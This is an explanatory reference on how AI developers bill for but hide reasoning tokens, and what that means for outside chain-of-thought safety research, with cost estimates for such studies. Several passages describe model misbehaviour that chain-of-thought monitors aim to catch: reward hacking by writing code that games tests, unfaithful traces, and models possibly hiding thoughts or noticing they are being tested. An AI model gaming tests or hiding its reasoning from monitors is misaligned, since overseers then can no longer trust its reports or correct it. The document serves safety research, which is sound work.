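# Paying for hidden reasoning tokens: what it means for outside research on chain-of-thought safety

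## What reasoning tokens are and why developers hide them

Reasoning tokens are the tokens that a language model generates while it works towards an answer, before or between the parts of the reply that its user reads. Models take in and generate text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. Companies that offer their models through a programming interface (an API) mostly charge per token, with a higher rate for the text the model generates than for the text the customer sends. *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic's announcement of its two May 2025 models, lists the larger one at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Reasoning tokens count as output, so customers pay the higher rate for them. With many closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, customers never receive the reasoning text they have paid for.

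A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Users had already spent a couple of years getting ordinary models to do something similar by adding "think step by step" to their prompts. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to do this through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, with one attempt at each, while the ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12%. The new model also scored higher when it spent more time on a problem. Similarly, *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions improved with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, so each doubling produced roughly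 the same gain. A researcher who turns reasoning off to save money is therefore studying a weaker model.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which a customer asks "What is the capital of France?" and requests a summary of the reasoning. The response contains a visible answer of six words and a four-sentence reasoning summary under the heading "Answering a simple question". The summary gives the capital as Paris, mentions the city's charm and ends with a decision to keep the reply short. OpenAI does not return the raw trace, which is the chain of thought as the model generated it, so the customer cannot find out whether the remark about charm appeared there in those words, or at all.

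Customers still pay for the raw trace. OpenAI returns a count of reasoning tokens with each response. In the example in its guide, the model generated 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens, so about 86% of the output charge is for text the customer does not get. Hard problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If the model reaches its token limit while it is still reasoning, the customer pays and may receive no answer.

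### Why safety researchers want the raw trace

Hiding the chain of thought is a nuisance for someone who wants a working script or a correct sum. It is a greater loss for safety researchers, because the chain of thought may show why a model did something as well as what it did.

A reasoning trace's value as a record depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the factors and computation that produced the answer. Suppose a researcher adds a hint to an exam question and the model changes its answer to match, but its trace gives a derivation that never mentions the hint. That trace is unfaithful. Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it sees no specific reason why a trace must accurately describe the model's real reasoning. So even a researcher who has the full trace cannot treat it as a transcript of the computation.

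Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can detect a given behaviour from a model's trace, actions and output. For example, a second model reads a coding agent's trace, finds the words "Let's hack" and flags the run. A trace can leave out a lot and still be useful for this, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete target than faithfulness. It proposes easy-to-run measures of two aspects of monitorability: legibility (whether a reader can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

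Such a monitor often checks for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting the grading instead of doing what the task's author intended. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new frontier models* (2025), Alex Albert of Anthropic described a typical case in which a model produces extra code to satisfy all the tests when it should not have.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for reading traces while that is still possible. Many of its roughly forty authors work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They argue that when developers reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, as in the simplest version of the method, the trace is under much less pressure than the answer to look good. The trace may therefore contain things that training would have removed from the answer, such as an intent to misbehave.

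Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which can carry out only a limited number of serial steps to produce one token. Any longer chain of steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. A model therefore needs its reasoning trace for hard enough tasks, and people can read the trace by default because the model learned language from human writing. Models often reason in text on easier tasks too, though they don't need to.

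Researchers have already used traces to catch agents that exploit flaws in their reward, to identify a model whose stated goals differ from its actual ones, and to tell when a model has detected that it is being tested. Korbak and colleagues caution that a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety, because the reasoning that would reveal a problem may have happened inside the network, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

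The paper also calls the opportunity fragile. Heavier reinforcement learning could push traces away from readable English. Developers could start training the traces themselves to be shorter or less offensive, and new architectures could reason in strings of numbers instead of text. The paper therefore asks developers, "as well as the broader research community", to build standard tests of monitorability, though most of that community cannot read the traces of the models in question.

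### From o1 to Claude 4

Developers have hidden reasoning tokens since the first of these models, OpenAI's o1, which was announced on 12 September 2024. In a section headed "Hiding the Chains of Thought", OpenAI's announcement said that users would not see the model's raw traces, apart from several printed there from an early version to show what o1 could do. OpenAI acknowledged that this decision had disadvantages. ChatGPT users got a model-written summary instead. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the same day by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), reported that API customers were billed for the reasoning tokens but saw nothing of them in the response.

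Anthropic, by contrast, initially showed its model's thinking "in raw form" when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. It cited trust and alignment research, noting that its own researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer to identify possible deception. But it called the feature a research preview and said it would reconsider the decision for future releases.

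Anthropic began replacing long reasoning traces with summaries written by a smaller model when it released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025. It said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need a summary, and that customers who required raw traces for advanced prompt engineering could contact its sales team. In its documentation as of October 2025, Anthropic told customers that they would pay for the full reasoning, not the summary, and that the billed token count would not match the tokens they could see. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned the full reasoning.

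Google finished hiding its Gemini models' raw reasoning in the same month, in the second of two steps that complaints often treat as one. Some months earlier, it had removed raw traces from the API but left them visible in AI Studio, the website where developers try the models out. At its I/O conference in May 2025, it introduced summaries in both places, as *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) explained on 23 May. API customers, who had been getting no reasoning at all, now got summaries, but AI Studio users lost the raw traces and were angry. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one of them recalled boasting that Google was the only company willing to show raw reasoning, although Anthropic had been doing so since February. Google's staff conceded in the same thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug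 prompts and check the model's assumptions.

So between September 2024 and May 2025 three leading developers settled on much the same arrangement, though their current terms differ in detail.

### The reasons developers give, and the replies

Developers hide reasoning tokens partly to prevent copying, though they discuss this reason least. OpenAI listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons in 2024 without elaborating. Willison took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to be trained on reasoning work it had paid for. In this practice, called distillation, a competitor trains its own model to imitate the output of a stronger one. A raw trace is more useful for this than an answer alone because it contains the steps. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of dishonest billing, also puts the risk of helping competitors first among providers' motives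 for concealment.

Anthropic explained the Claude 4 summaries differently in different places. The announcement mentioned only the length of the traces. The company cited "better securing our models" in a statement to Axios (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025) and preventing misuse in its documentation. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* (2025) reported that a draft of the company's blog post also cited its "competitive advantages", which the published announcement left out. These reasons can all be true.

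The fear of copying is credible, but it doesn't require developers to treat every customer alike. Copying a model takes traces in bulk, whereas a safety study may need only a few thousand, and a contract can forbid training on them. Anthropic's offer of raw traces through its sales team suggests that exceptions are workable, even if the offer was meant for prompt engineers rather than safety researchers. The protection from hiding traces is also incomplete. OpenAI said that it teaches the model to reproduce useful ideas from the trace in the answer, and a competitor can train on answers.

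Developers also worry about misuse. In February 2025, while it was still showing raw traces, Anthropic warned that malicious users might study them to build better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. A trace may also contain dangerous material that the answer leaves out, such as information about weapons or cyberattacks. Hoque and colleagues also point out that intermediate steps could leak private information about users.

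For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic planned a much narrower remedy than giving everyone a summary. It would encrypt only the harmful part of a trace, show the user a notice in its place, and do this rarely. This approach depends on recognising harmful passages reliably, and mistakes matter more as models become more capable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its predecessor, and a developer could reasonably decide that selective encryption was no longer enough for the general public. That still wouldn't be a reason to keep the traces from vetted researchers, since vetting is how a developer would screen out malicious users.

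The remaining reason comes from safety research. OpenAI wants to be able to monitor traces, for example for signs that a model is manipulating its user. It argued that this requires the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company cannot train the trace to comply with policy or please customers. An untrained trace will sometimes contain things that no company wants to publish, so OpenAI hides it. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI o1* called this approach a good sign, because the model would have no incentive to hide deceptive thoughts. Another was confused, because OpenAI had also written in the same post that it taught the model its safety rules by integrating them into the chain of thought. Perhaps OpenAI trains the model to reason about the rules without penalising thoughts that break them, but outsiders cannot check this because the traces are hidden.

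A company can publish a reasoning trace without first applying character training to it, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic warned readers that they would find the trace detached in tone and sometimes wrong or half-baked. But it is less clear whether a company can keep publishing untrained traces. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers make traces visible, but took no position. They reasoned that once the public can read traces, a company comes under pressure to train them to look safe and to avoid legal and reputational trouble, and that this training may make them less informative. There is some experimental evidence for this effect. Anthropic also raised the more speculative possibility that models might come to hide some of their thoughts if they learn in training that those thoughts will be displayed.

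Safety researchers should take this reason more seriously than any other the developers give, but it applies mainly to showing traces to millions of users. Letting a few researchers read them under an agreement would create far less of that pressure, and those researchers could report publicly whether the traces are as informative as the developers hope.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, gave a plainer explanation on the forum, saying that very few people read the raw reasoning in the Gemini app. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported that he called the change "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model still reasons in full and the summary comes afterwards. The change was still a real loss for anyone who had been using the text, and Kilpatrick did not dispute that. He wrote in the thread that raw thoughts might in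 the long term become "a critical requirement of all AI systems".

Most of these replies come from people who worry about safety, but Willison objected in September 2024 as a customer. He could run a complex prompt and pay for every reasoning token without seeing how the model reached its answer, which he felt was "like a big step backwards". When Anthropic adopted the same billing rule for Claude 4, he called it "a frustrating note" in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*. A developer could fairly answer part of this objection by saying that the customer is buying a better reply and the tokens measure the work that went into it, much as a client pays a lawyer by the hour without reading the lawyer's notes. That is enough for someone who wants only the reply, but it doesn't help a researcher who studies the reasoning, and it assumes that the customer can trust the developer's token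 count.

### Two separate limits

Willison complains that he pays for reasoning tokens and cannot read them. The price limits how many responses a researcher can buy, and the concealment limits what the researcher can learn from each one. If OpenAI halved its prices, a study of reward hacking could collect twice as many suspicious programs, but the researcher still couldn't see whether the model had planned to cheat on any of them. Releasing the raw traces at current prices wouldn't make the study larger, but it would let the researcher read the reasoning behind each program.

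Either limit can occur without the other, and the table gives an example of each combination. The upper left cell contains an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights, so its raw trace is visible.

| | Charged | Free to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw trace visible** | An open-weight model rented by the token. The budget sets the number of responses, and each comes with its raw trace. | The o1 traces that OpenAI printed in its 2024 announcement. The text costs nothing, but the company chose the examples and there are only a few. |
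| **Raw trace hidden** | o1 through the API. The budget sets the number of responses, and each shows an answer and at most a summary. | The same closed model on research credits from its developer. The researcher can collect more responses and learns no more from each. |

Research credits move a study from the left column to the right. Moving it from the lower row to the upper one requires trace access, which is permission for an outsider to read a closed model's raw traces, and only the developer can grant it. Without the developer's help, a funder can get a researcher into the upper row only by paying for an open-weight model, which means studying a different model.

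## What each provider charges for and what it returns

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still charge for every reasoning token and return at most a summary. They report the token counts in different fields and often return no summary unless the customer asks for one. Their terms also change every few months, so researchers should record the date they checked them.

### OpenAI

OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens. According to OpenAI's *Pricing* page of 21 September 2026, the flagship GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with the output rate rising to $75 for long contexts. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 for input and $20 for output, a promotional price that OpenAI promised only until 21 November. OpenAI also sells the smaller GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 per million output tokens, so a reasoning token from Astra costs a hundred times as much as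 one from Luna. By 22 November OpenAI already recommended a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for most reasoning work. To budget for a study, researchers therefore need the price of the exact model on the day the study runs.

Each response includes a usage object with the token counts. In the OpenAI example described earlier, the 1,024 reasoning tokens appear in a nested field, `output_tokens_details.reasoning_tokens`. The 1,186 in `output_tokens` already includes them, so adding the two numbers would overstate the bill. At GPT-6 Astra's September rates, the response, with its 75 input tokens, would cost about 6 cents, including 5.1 cents for reasoning. The remaining 162 output tokens are the visible answer plus, in some cases, a few formatting tokens that the customer doesn't see either. These figures are correct only if the token counts are, and some customers dispute the counts for the GPT-5.6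 models.

OpenAI sends a summary only if the customer requests one through the `summary` setting. The value `auto` selects the most detailed summary available for the model. OpenAI may require organisation verification before it provides summaries for its latest models. A research group should complete this before collecting data, because summaries can't be added to existing responses and the group would have to pay for new ones.

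Customers can also receive the reasoning in encrypted form, which they cannot read. A model works better when it calls a tool or continues a conversation if it still has its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI normally stores. If the customer has told OpenAI not to store responses, or has a zero-data-retention agreement, the response includes the reasoning as an encrypted item, which the customer sends back with the next request. In June 2026 customers had to request these items, but by November OpenAI included them by default.

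An encrypted item lets the model resume its reasoning, but it gives a researcher nothing to analyse and rules out some experiments. Starting with GPT-6.2, for example, a researcher can't keep the model's reasoning, change an earlier message and see whether the next answer changes, because OpenAI drops a reasoning item if the customer has edited anything before it. OpenAI also drops items that the customer moves to another organisation, another model family or a less capable model, and it describes these removals as one of its safeguards against distillation. A removal doesn't necessarily cause an error, so researchers should log the `input_transformations` field, which gives the reason for each one. Otherwise they may think the model still has its earlier reasoning when it doesn't.

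If a response reaches the customer's output cap or fills the context window, OpenAI returns it with the status `incomplete` and charges for it even if it contains no visible answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models. On GPT-6 Astra, a response that used all 25,000 without reaching an answer would cost $1.25.

### Anthropic

Anthropic still bills the full reasoning at the output rate, but it doesn't charge for writing the summary. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, as of 30 July 2026, gives an example of a response with 348 output tokens, of which the field `output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens` counts 312 as reasoning. Reasoning therefore accounts for about 90% of the output charge in that example. The field counts tokens in the raw trace, and these are already included in the output total, as at OpenAI.

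The `display` setting controls whether the customer sees a summary of the reasoning. `summarized` includes the summary in the response, and `omitted` leaves the summary field empty. Both cost the same, and the only benefit of `omitted` is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. Safety researchers should therefore request the summaries even if they haven't yet decided how to use them.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return summaries by default, but Opus 4.7 and every Claude 5 model default to `omitted`. A researcher who reruns an old script that relies on the default will pay for a newer model's reasoning and get blank fields instead of summaries.

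Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought, including `summarized`, the fuller of the two values. This is more restrictive than the arrangement Anthropic announced with Claude 4, which replaced only the longest traces with summaries. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the returned text are still more detailed than the rest, a remnant of the older practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which returned its full reasoning, no longer appears in Anthropic's table of models.

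Researchers also can't rely on asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, may refuse such a request, with the refusal labeled `reasoning_extraction`. Even an ordinary prompt like "show all your thinking" might trigger this, so a pilot run should count these refusals.

Some recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching, covering what the model has found and what it will do next. Under `summarized`, these updates come back in the same kind of block as the reasoning summaries, so researchers studying agents can't tell them apart. That matters for work on monitorability, because a note written for an audience is weaker evidence about hidden intentions than the model's private reasoning. A third display value, `updates`, which is still in beta, returns the progress updates and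 leaves the reasoning blank, so researchers can identify the updates in that run but lose the summaries.

Anthropic sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in a field called `signature`, which the customer passes back unchanged during tool use. On most recent models, Anthropic keeps the reasoning from earlier turns by default and bills it as input. In a long agent run, the customer therefore pays for a passage at the output rate when the model generates it and again at the lower input rate in later turns, without ever reading it. Anthropic's newest models also check whether the conversation before a reasoning block has changed, and can return an error if it has, so the experiment that edits an earlier message is difficult at Anthropic too.

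### Google

Google reports reasoning tokens separately from the answer. As of 13 June 2026, *Gemini thinking* gives the price of a response as the sum of its output and thinking tokens. The field `thoughtsTokenCount` holds the thinking tokens, and `candidatesTokenCount` holds the answer tokens. A researcher has to add the two to get the total, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already include reasoning in the output count. A script that treats all three companies alike will therefore miscalculate costs for at least one of them.

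Customers who set `includeThoughts` to true get a reasoning summary, which Google calls a thought summary. Google charges for the full thoughts regardless of the summary's length. Its newer Interactions API returns an encrypted signature with every step of reasoning, but Google warns that the summary may be empty, for example because the model did too little reasoning to summarise. The model may therefore have reasoned even when the summary is blank, and the token count is a better guide to whether it did. As with Claude's encrypted blocks, sending Google's signatures back adds to the input charge.

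Google customers can also pay for a lot of reasoning and receive no answer. In *thinkingLevel* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user described asking Gemini 3.5 Flash for the address of one page on a company's website. The prompt was 42 tokens long and the thinking level was set to `low`, but the model generated 63,853 thought tokens and no answer. The user logged 391 calls over two days in June. Most used between 700 and 2,000 thought tokens, but 40 used more than 10,000 each and accounted for 90% of all the thought tokens.

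This user's report contains some inconsistencies. The user puts thinking tokens at 89% of everything billed, but the post's totals work out to 77%. The user also claims both to have set the level to `low` in every call and to have set it partway through. Still, the logged calls are specific, and a second user in the thread reported something similar on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where two of nine calls at `low` used about 62,900 thought tokens. That user's calls at `medium` all stayed below 1,400. Nine calls are too few to establish that `medium` is safer, but they show why a pilot should record every call's token count as well as the average.

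### xAI

xAI puts the number of reasoning tokens for its Grok models in a usage field called `reasoning_tokens`. Some Grok models can also return their reasoning in encrypted form, which customers send back to continue a conversation. Customers need xAI's Responses API for this, because xAI provides no field for the encrypted text in its Chat Completions interface.

Google Cloud also sells access to Grok. The Grok 4.1 Fast example in its *Reasoning for Grok Models* lists reasoning tokens separately from completion tokens and has no field for the reasoning text. Someone who totals only the completion tokens would miss the reasoning tokens. Before a large run on Grok, it is worth making a few calls on the platform the study will use and comparing the charge with both counts.

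Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 always reason, and they default to `high` effort unless the customer chooses another level. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for evaluating models from several companies, accepts `none` as an effort level for Grok but handles it by omitting the setting. A researcher who uses Inspect to request no reasoning from these models would therefore presumably get reasoning at `high` effort.

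### Services that return the raw trace

Some services, such as OpenRouter, charge for reasoning tokens and return them. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one interface. According to its *Reasoning Tokens*, it charges for reasoning tokens as output and can return the reasoning of models that support this. With an open-weight model such as one of DeepSeek's, customers can read the reasoning they paid for and check whether its length roughly matches the number of tokens billed.

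But OpenRouter can only pass on what it receives. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's raw trace to customers under any setting, so they can't get it through an intermediary either. Researchers who collect reasoning from several models through OpenRouter should record whether each model returns a raw trace or a summary, because both may arrive through the same interface. If they run an open-weight model on hardware they control, they can see the raw trace, and they pay for computing time instead of tokens.

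### Settings that limit spending

Researchers can reduce the bill by making the model reason less, but this also changes what they are studying. The main control at all four companies is an effort level, which Google calls a thinking level. OpenAI's levels range from `none` to `max`, depending on the model. OpenAI notes that higher effort can increase the number of tokens but does not change a model's price per token.

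The effort setting affects whether the model reasons at all, as well as how long it reasons. Anthropic says that Claude almost always reasons before it answers at `high`, and skips reasoning on simple tasks at `low`. If a study adds a hint to half of its exam questions, the hint may make those questions look simple, and at low effort the model may then answer them without reasoning. The two halves would differ in the amount of reasoning as well as in the hint. Researchers could see this difference in the token counts, so the counts belong in the results even when the cost is of no interest.

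Leaving the reasoning level at its default doesn't make models comparable, because the defaults differ. The default is `medium` for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but `high` for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 to 4.7 and the Claude models that Anthropic's guide covered in July 2026. Two companies may also mean different things by `high`. Researchers should choose the level explicitly and report it with the average number of reasoning tokens.

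In a test script published by Anthropic, switching effort from `high` to `medium` partway through a conversation invalidated the prompt cache, the stored copy of earlier text that a customer can reuse at a discount, so 3,546 tokens had to be cached again. OpenAI lets customers change the level on supported models without losing the cache, but the effort field in the response still shows the original level, so researchers have to record the change separately.

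A thinking budget is set as a number of tokens instead of a level. Google Cloud describes it as an upper limit for older Gemini models, though Google warns in its developer guide that a model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget. Budgets would suit a study of how longer reasoning affects honesty or cheating, because the researcher could vary the length directly, but they are disappearing. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a budget of between 128 and 32,768 tokens, but Google recommends levels for Gemini 3. Among Claude models, Opus 4.5 accepts a budget, while Opus 4.7 and its successors return an error if given one.

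An output cap, called `max_output_tokens` at OpenAI and `max_tokens` at Anthropic, sets a firm limit on reasoning and answer tokens combined. It is well suited to preventing an unexpectedly large charge on a single call. But Anthropic applies the cap to each request separately, so an agent task that takes 20 requests with a cap of 16,000 tokens could still use 320,000 output tokens.

A low cap can also bias the results. It cuts off the responses with the longest reasoning, which often come from the hardest tasks. If a model is more likely to cheat when a task is hard, discarding the unfinished responses will make it look more honest than it is. It is better to set the cap well above the longest reasoning seen in the pilot and to report how many responses were still cut off.

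Customers can't turn reasoning off in many recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7, so researchers can't use the same model without reasoning as a control. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a `minimal` level, but Google doesn't guarantee that this turns reasoning off. Claude Haiku 5.5 can run without reasoning at `high` effort or below, and Gemini 2.5 Flash can do so with a reasoning budget of zero. A researcher who needs the comparison may have to study one of these smaller models.

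Anthropic also suggests steering the model with an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating." In an experiment this is a poor substitute for a setting, because it changes the prompt, and any difference in behaviour could come from the wording. When results can wait, OpenAI's batch service is a better way to save money, because it halves the price of GPT-6 Astra, to $25 per million output tokens, without requiring a lower effort level.

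### The terms side by side

The dates in the table are those of the providers' pages.

| Provider | Charge for reasoning tokens | Where the count appears | What the customer can read | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output rate, which is $50 per million for GPT-6 Astra | `output_tokens_details.reasoning_tokens`, included in the output total | A summary on request. The latest models may require organisation verification. | 22 November 2026; price from 21 September 2026 |
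| Anthropic | Output rate for the full reasoning; the summary is free | `output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens`, included in the output total | A summary, by default on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier and on request on newer models | 25 November 2026; charge and count from 30 July 2026 |
| Google | The full thoughts, added to the answer | `thoughtsTokenCount`, separate from the answer's tokens | A summary on request | 13 June 2026 |
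| xAI | To be confirmed with a test call | `reasoning_tokens` | Some models return encrypted reasoning, which the customer can't read | 2026, for Grok 4.3 |
| OpenRouter | Output rate | The customer can count the returned text | The reasoning itself, for models that support it | Undated |

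## Estimating a study's cost and the share spent on unseen text

A study's token bill depends on the number of calls, the length of each call and two prices. OpenAI multiplies the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds up the results. For a study in which every call is a single question and answer, this gives:

> cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + visible tokens) × output price)

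The token counts are averages per call. The prices are per token, so a list price of $30 per million becomes $0.00003. Researchers know the number of calls from their design, can count the input tokens in advance, and can usually estimate the number of visible tokens if the model has to answer in a fixed format. Reasoning tokens are harder to estimate because researchers don't know how many there will be until the model has run, and they often make up most of the bill.

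Two more measures help show what a study gets for its money. The hidden share is the fraction of the cost spent on reasoning tokens whose text the researcher never receives. The cost per usable observation is the total cost divided by the number of responses that can count as evidence on the study's question. Both measures are introduced in this reference, so papers and grant applications that use them should define them.

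> hidden share = (reasoning tokens × output price) ÷ cost of one call
>
> cost per usable observation = total cost ÷ usable observations

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the hidden share by the output price gives reasoning tokens ÷ (reasoning tokens + visible tokens + input tokens × input price ÷ output price). Prices affect the share only through their ratio, so if a provider cuts both by the same percentage, the study costs less but the hidden share doesn't change.

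### An example with 17,500 calls

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model admits to using a hint. The figures here are illustrative. The researcher has 500 exam questions and writes seven prompts for each, one plain and six with different hints. Models answer differently from one run to the next, so the researcher samples every prompt five times. That makes 500 × 7 × 5 = 17,500 calls, of which 15,000 contain a hint.

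If an average call has 300 input tokens, 4,000 reasoning tokens and 300 visible output tokens, and the model costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.0015 per call and the 4,300 output tokens cost $0.129. OpenAI charged these rates in September 2026 for `chat-latest`, which it lists under ChatGPT. Each call then costs $0.1305, and the study costs about $2,284. The reasoning tokens cost $0.12 per call, or $2,100 in total, so the hidden share is 92% of the cost.

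If the hint changes the answer in 15% of the 15,000 hinted samples, the researcher has 2,250 usable observations at about $1.02 each. The other 15,250 calls are still necessary, because the researcher needs the plain ones for comparison and can't tell in advance which hinted ones will be useful.

The cost of each usable observation depends as much on the 15% rate as on the token price. If the hint changes the answer in only 5% of samples, each usable observation costs $3.05, and at 1% it costs over $15. Some answers would have changed by chance even without the hint. If chance accounts for 3 of the 15 percentage points, as estimated from the plain samples, only about 1,800 changes are due to the hint, at $1.27 each, and the researcher can't tell which ones they are.

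### The same study at November 2026 prices

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 on 13 November. With the same token counts as before, the study would cost:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call | $0.1744 | $0.0872 |
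| 17,500 calls | $3,052 | $1,526 |
| Hidden share | 92% | 92% |
| Each of 2,250 usable observations | $1.36 | $0.68 |

The Opus study costs half as much in the table only because the table assumes that both models reason for 4,000 tokens. If Opus needed about 8,360 reasoning tokens for the same questions, the two studies would cost the same.

Two models with the same list prices can cost very different amounts to run. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's more expensive model, has the same list prices as GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet OpenAI claims that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, Astra cost about 5% as much as Fable and scored 5.5 points higher. OpenAI was comparing its own model with a competitor's, and it left out nine tasks on which a substitute model had taken over from Fable. Even if the true cost gap is much smaller, a researcher who compared only list prices would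 have missed it.

The same is true of successive models from one company. Mynavi News reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, spent $6.24 per task on GPT-6 Astra and $4.00 on GPT-6.2 Astra, both at their highest reasoning setting. The cost per task fell by 36%, while input and output prices fell by 20%. Shorter output probably explains part of the difference, since OpenAI says the new model used 22% fewer output tokens on its in-house test of office work. A cost estimate therefore needs token counts from the exact model in the study rather than from its predecessor.

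### Effort, samples and discounts

Raising the effort level makes the model reason for longer, and the bill grows almost in proportion. OpenAI gives the range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on how complex the problem is. At the example's original prices of $5 and $30, the 17,500 calls would cost:

| Average reasoning tokens | Cost of the study | Hidden share |
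|---|---|---|
| 500 | $446 | 59% |
| 4,000 | $2,284 | 92% |
| 20,000 | $10,684 | 98% |

Low effort always minimizes the cost per call, but not necessarily the cost per usable observation. Suppose that at 500 reasoning tokens the model follows the hint in only 3% of samples. The study then has far fewer usable observations, only 450, and each costs 99 cents, almost the same as before.

Repeated samples also raise the bill in proportion, but each adds less information than a sample from a new question would, because answers to the same question tend to agree with each other more than answers to different questions do. Statisticians account for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of samples divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of samples per question and ρ is the correlation between two samples of the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the 2,500 samples for one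 of the six hints, taken five per question, are equivalent to about 833 independent ones. Taking ten samples per question would double the bill to $4,568 and raise the effective sample size only to 909, whereas doubling the number of questions would raise it to 1,667 for the same cost.

A researcher with money left over should usually spend it on more questions before more samples per prompt. Each prompt still needs a few samples to distinguish the effect of a hint from the model's ordinary variation, and good questions may be harder to find than tokens.

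Batch processing is the easiest way to save money. OpenAI and Anthropic both take 50% off input and output tokens for requests that can wait, which would cut the cost of the example on Opus 5.5 from $1,526 to $763. The hidden share stays the same because both prices fall by the same percentage.

Caching, by contrast, saves very little in a study like this one because it lowers only the input charge, which is $26 of the $2,284. Even free input would save the researcher only about 1%.

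### Long agent tasks

Caching matters a lot when the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results over many requests. Each request must include the whole history so far, so the input grows as the task goes on.

An illustrative task on Claude Opus 5.5 lasts 20 requests and starts with a 5,000-token prompt. At each step, the model generates 1,000 reasoning tokens and 200 visible tokens, and a tool returns 1,800 tokens. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default, so the history grows by 3,000 tokens per step. Over the whole task, the researcher pays for 670,000 input tokens and 24,000 output tokens. Without caching, the input costs $2.68 and the output $0.48, for a total of $3.16.

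With caching, the researcher pays $5 per million tokens to store each new piece of the history and $0.20 per million to reuse it. The input then costs about 43 cents and the task about 91 cents, a saving of 71%. The default cache lasts five minutes, so a researcher whose agent waits longer for a test suite may need the one-hour cache, which costs $8 per million tokens to fill.

The researcher pays for the reasoning once as output and again as input in later requests, so the hidden share has to include both charges. It is 37% without caching and 58% with it, because caching mostly lowers the cost of the visible part of the history.

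The length of the task matters more here than the length of any single piece of reasoning. If the agent takes 40 requests instead of 20, the cost without caching rises from $3.16 to $11.12, about three and a half times as much. Very long histories can also trigger a higher rate. When a request to GPT-6 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and multiplies the output price by 1.5 for the entire request (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic has no such surcharge on most of its recent models.

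The formula leaves out charges for tools. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens in the results. Its browser tool adds about 6,600 input tokens to each request, which comes to 53 cents over 20 requests on Opus 5.5 without caching. Anthropic's batch discount doesn't apply to agents that run on its managed service, because they need a live session.

### What a pilot has to measure

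Researchers can't look up the number of reasoning tokens, so they need a pilot, and its average can be badly wrong because reasoning lengths often have a long tail. The Gemini user from the previous section logged 391 calls, and 40 of them accounted for 90% of the thought tokens. A pilot of 20 calls drawn at random from that log would have about an 11% chance of including none of those 40. Its average would then be around a ninth of the true one, and a researcher who relied on it would run out of money early in the study.

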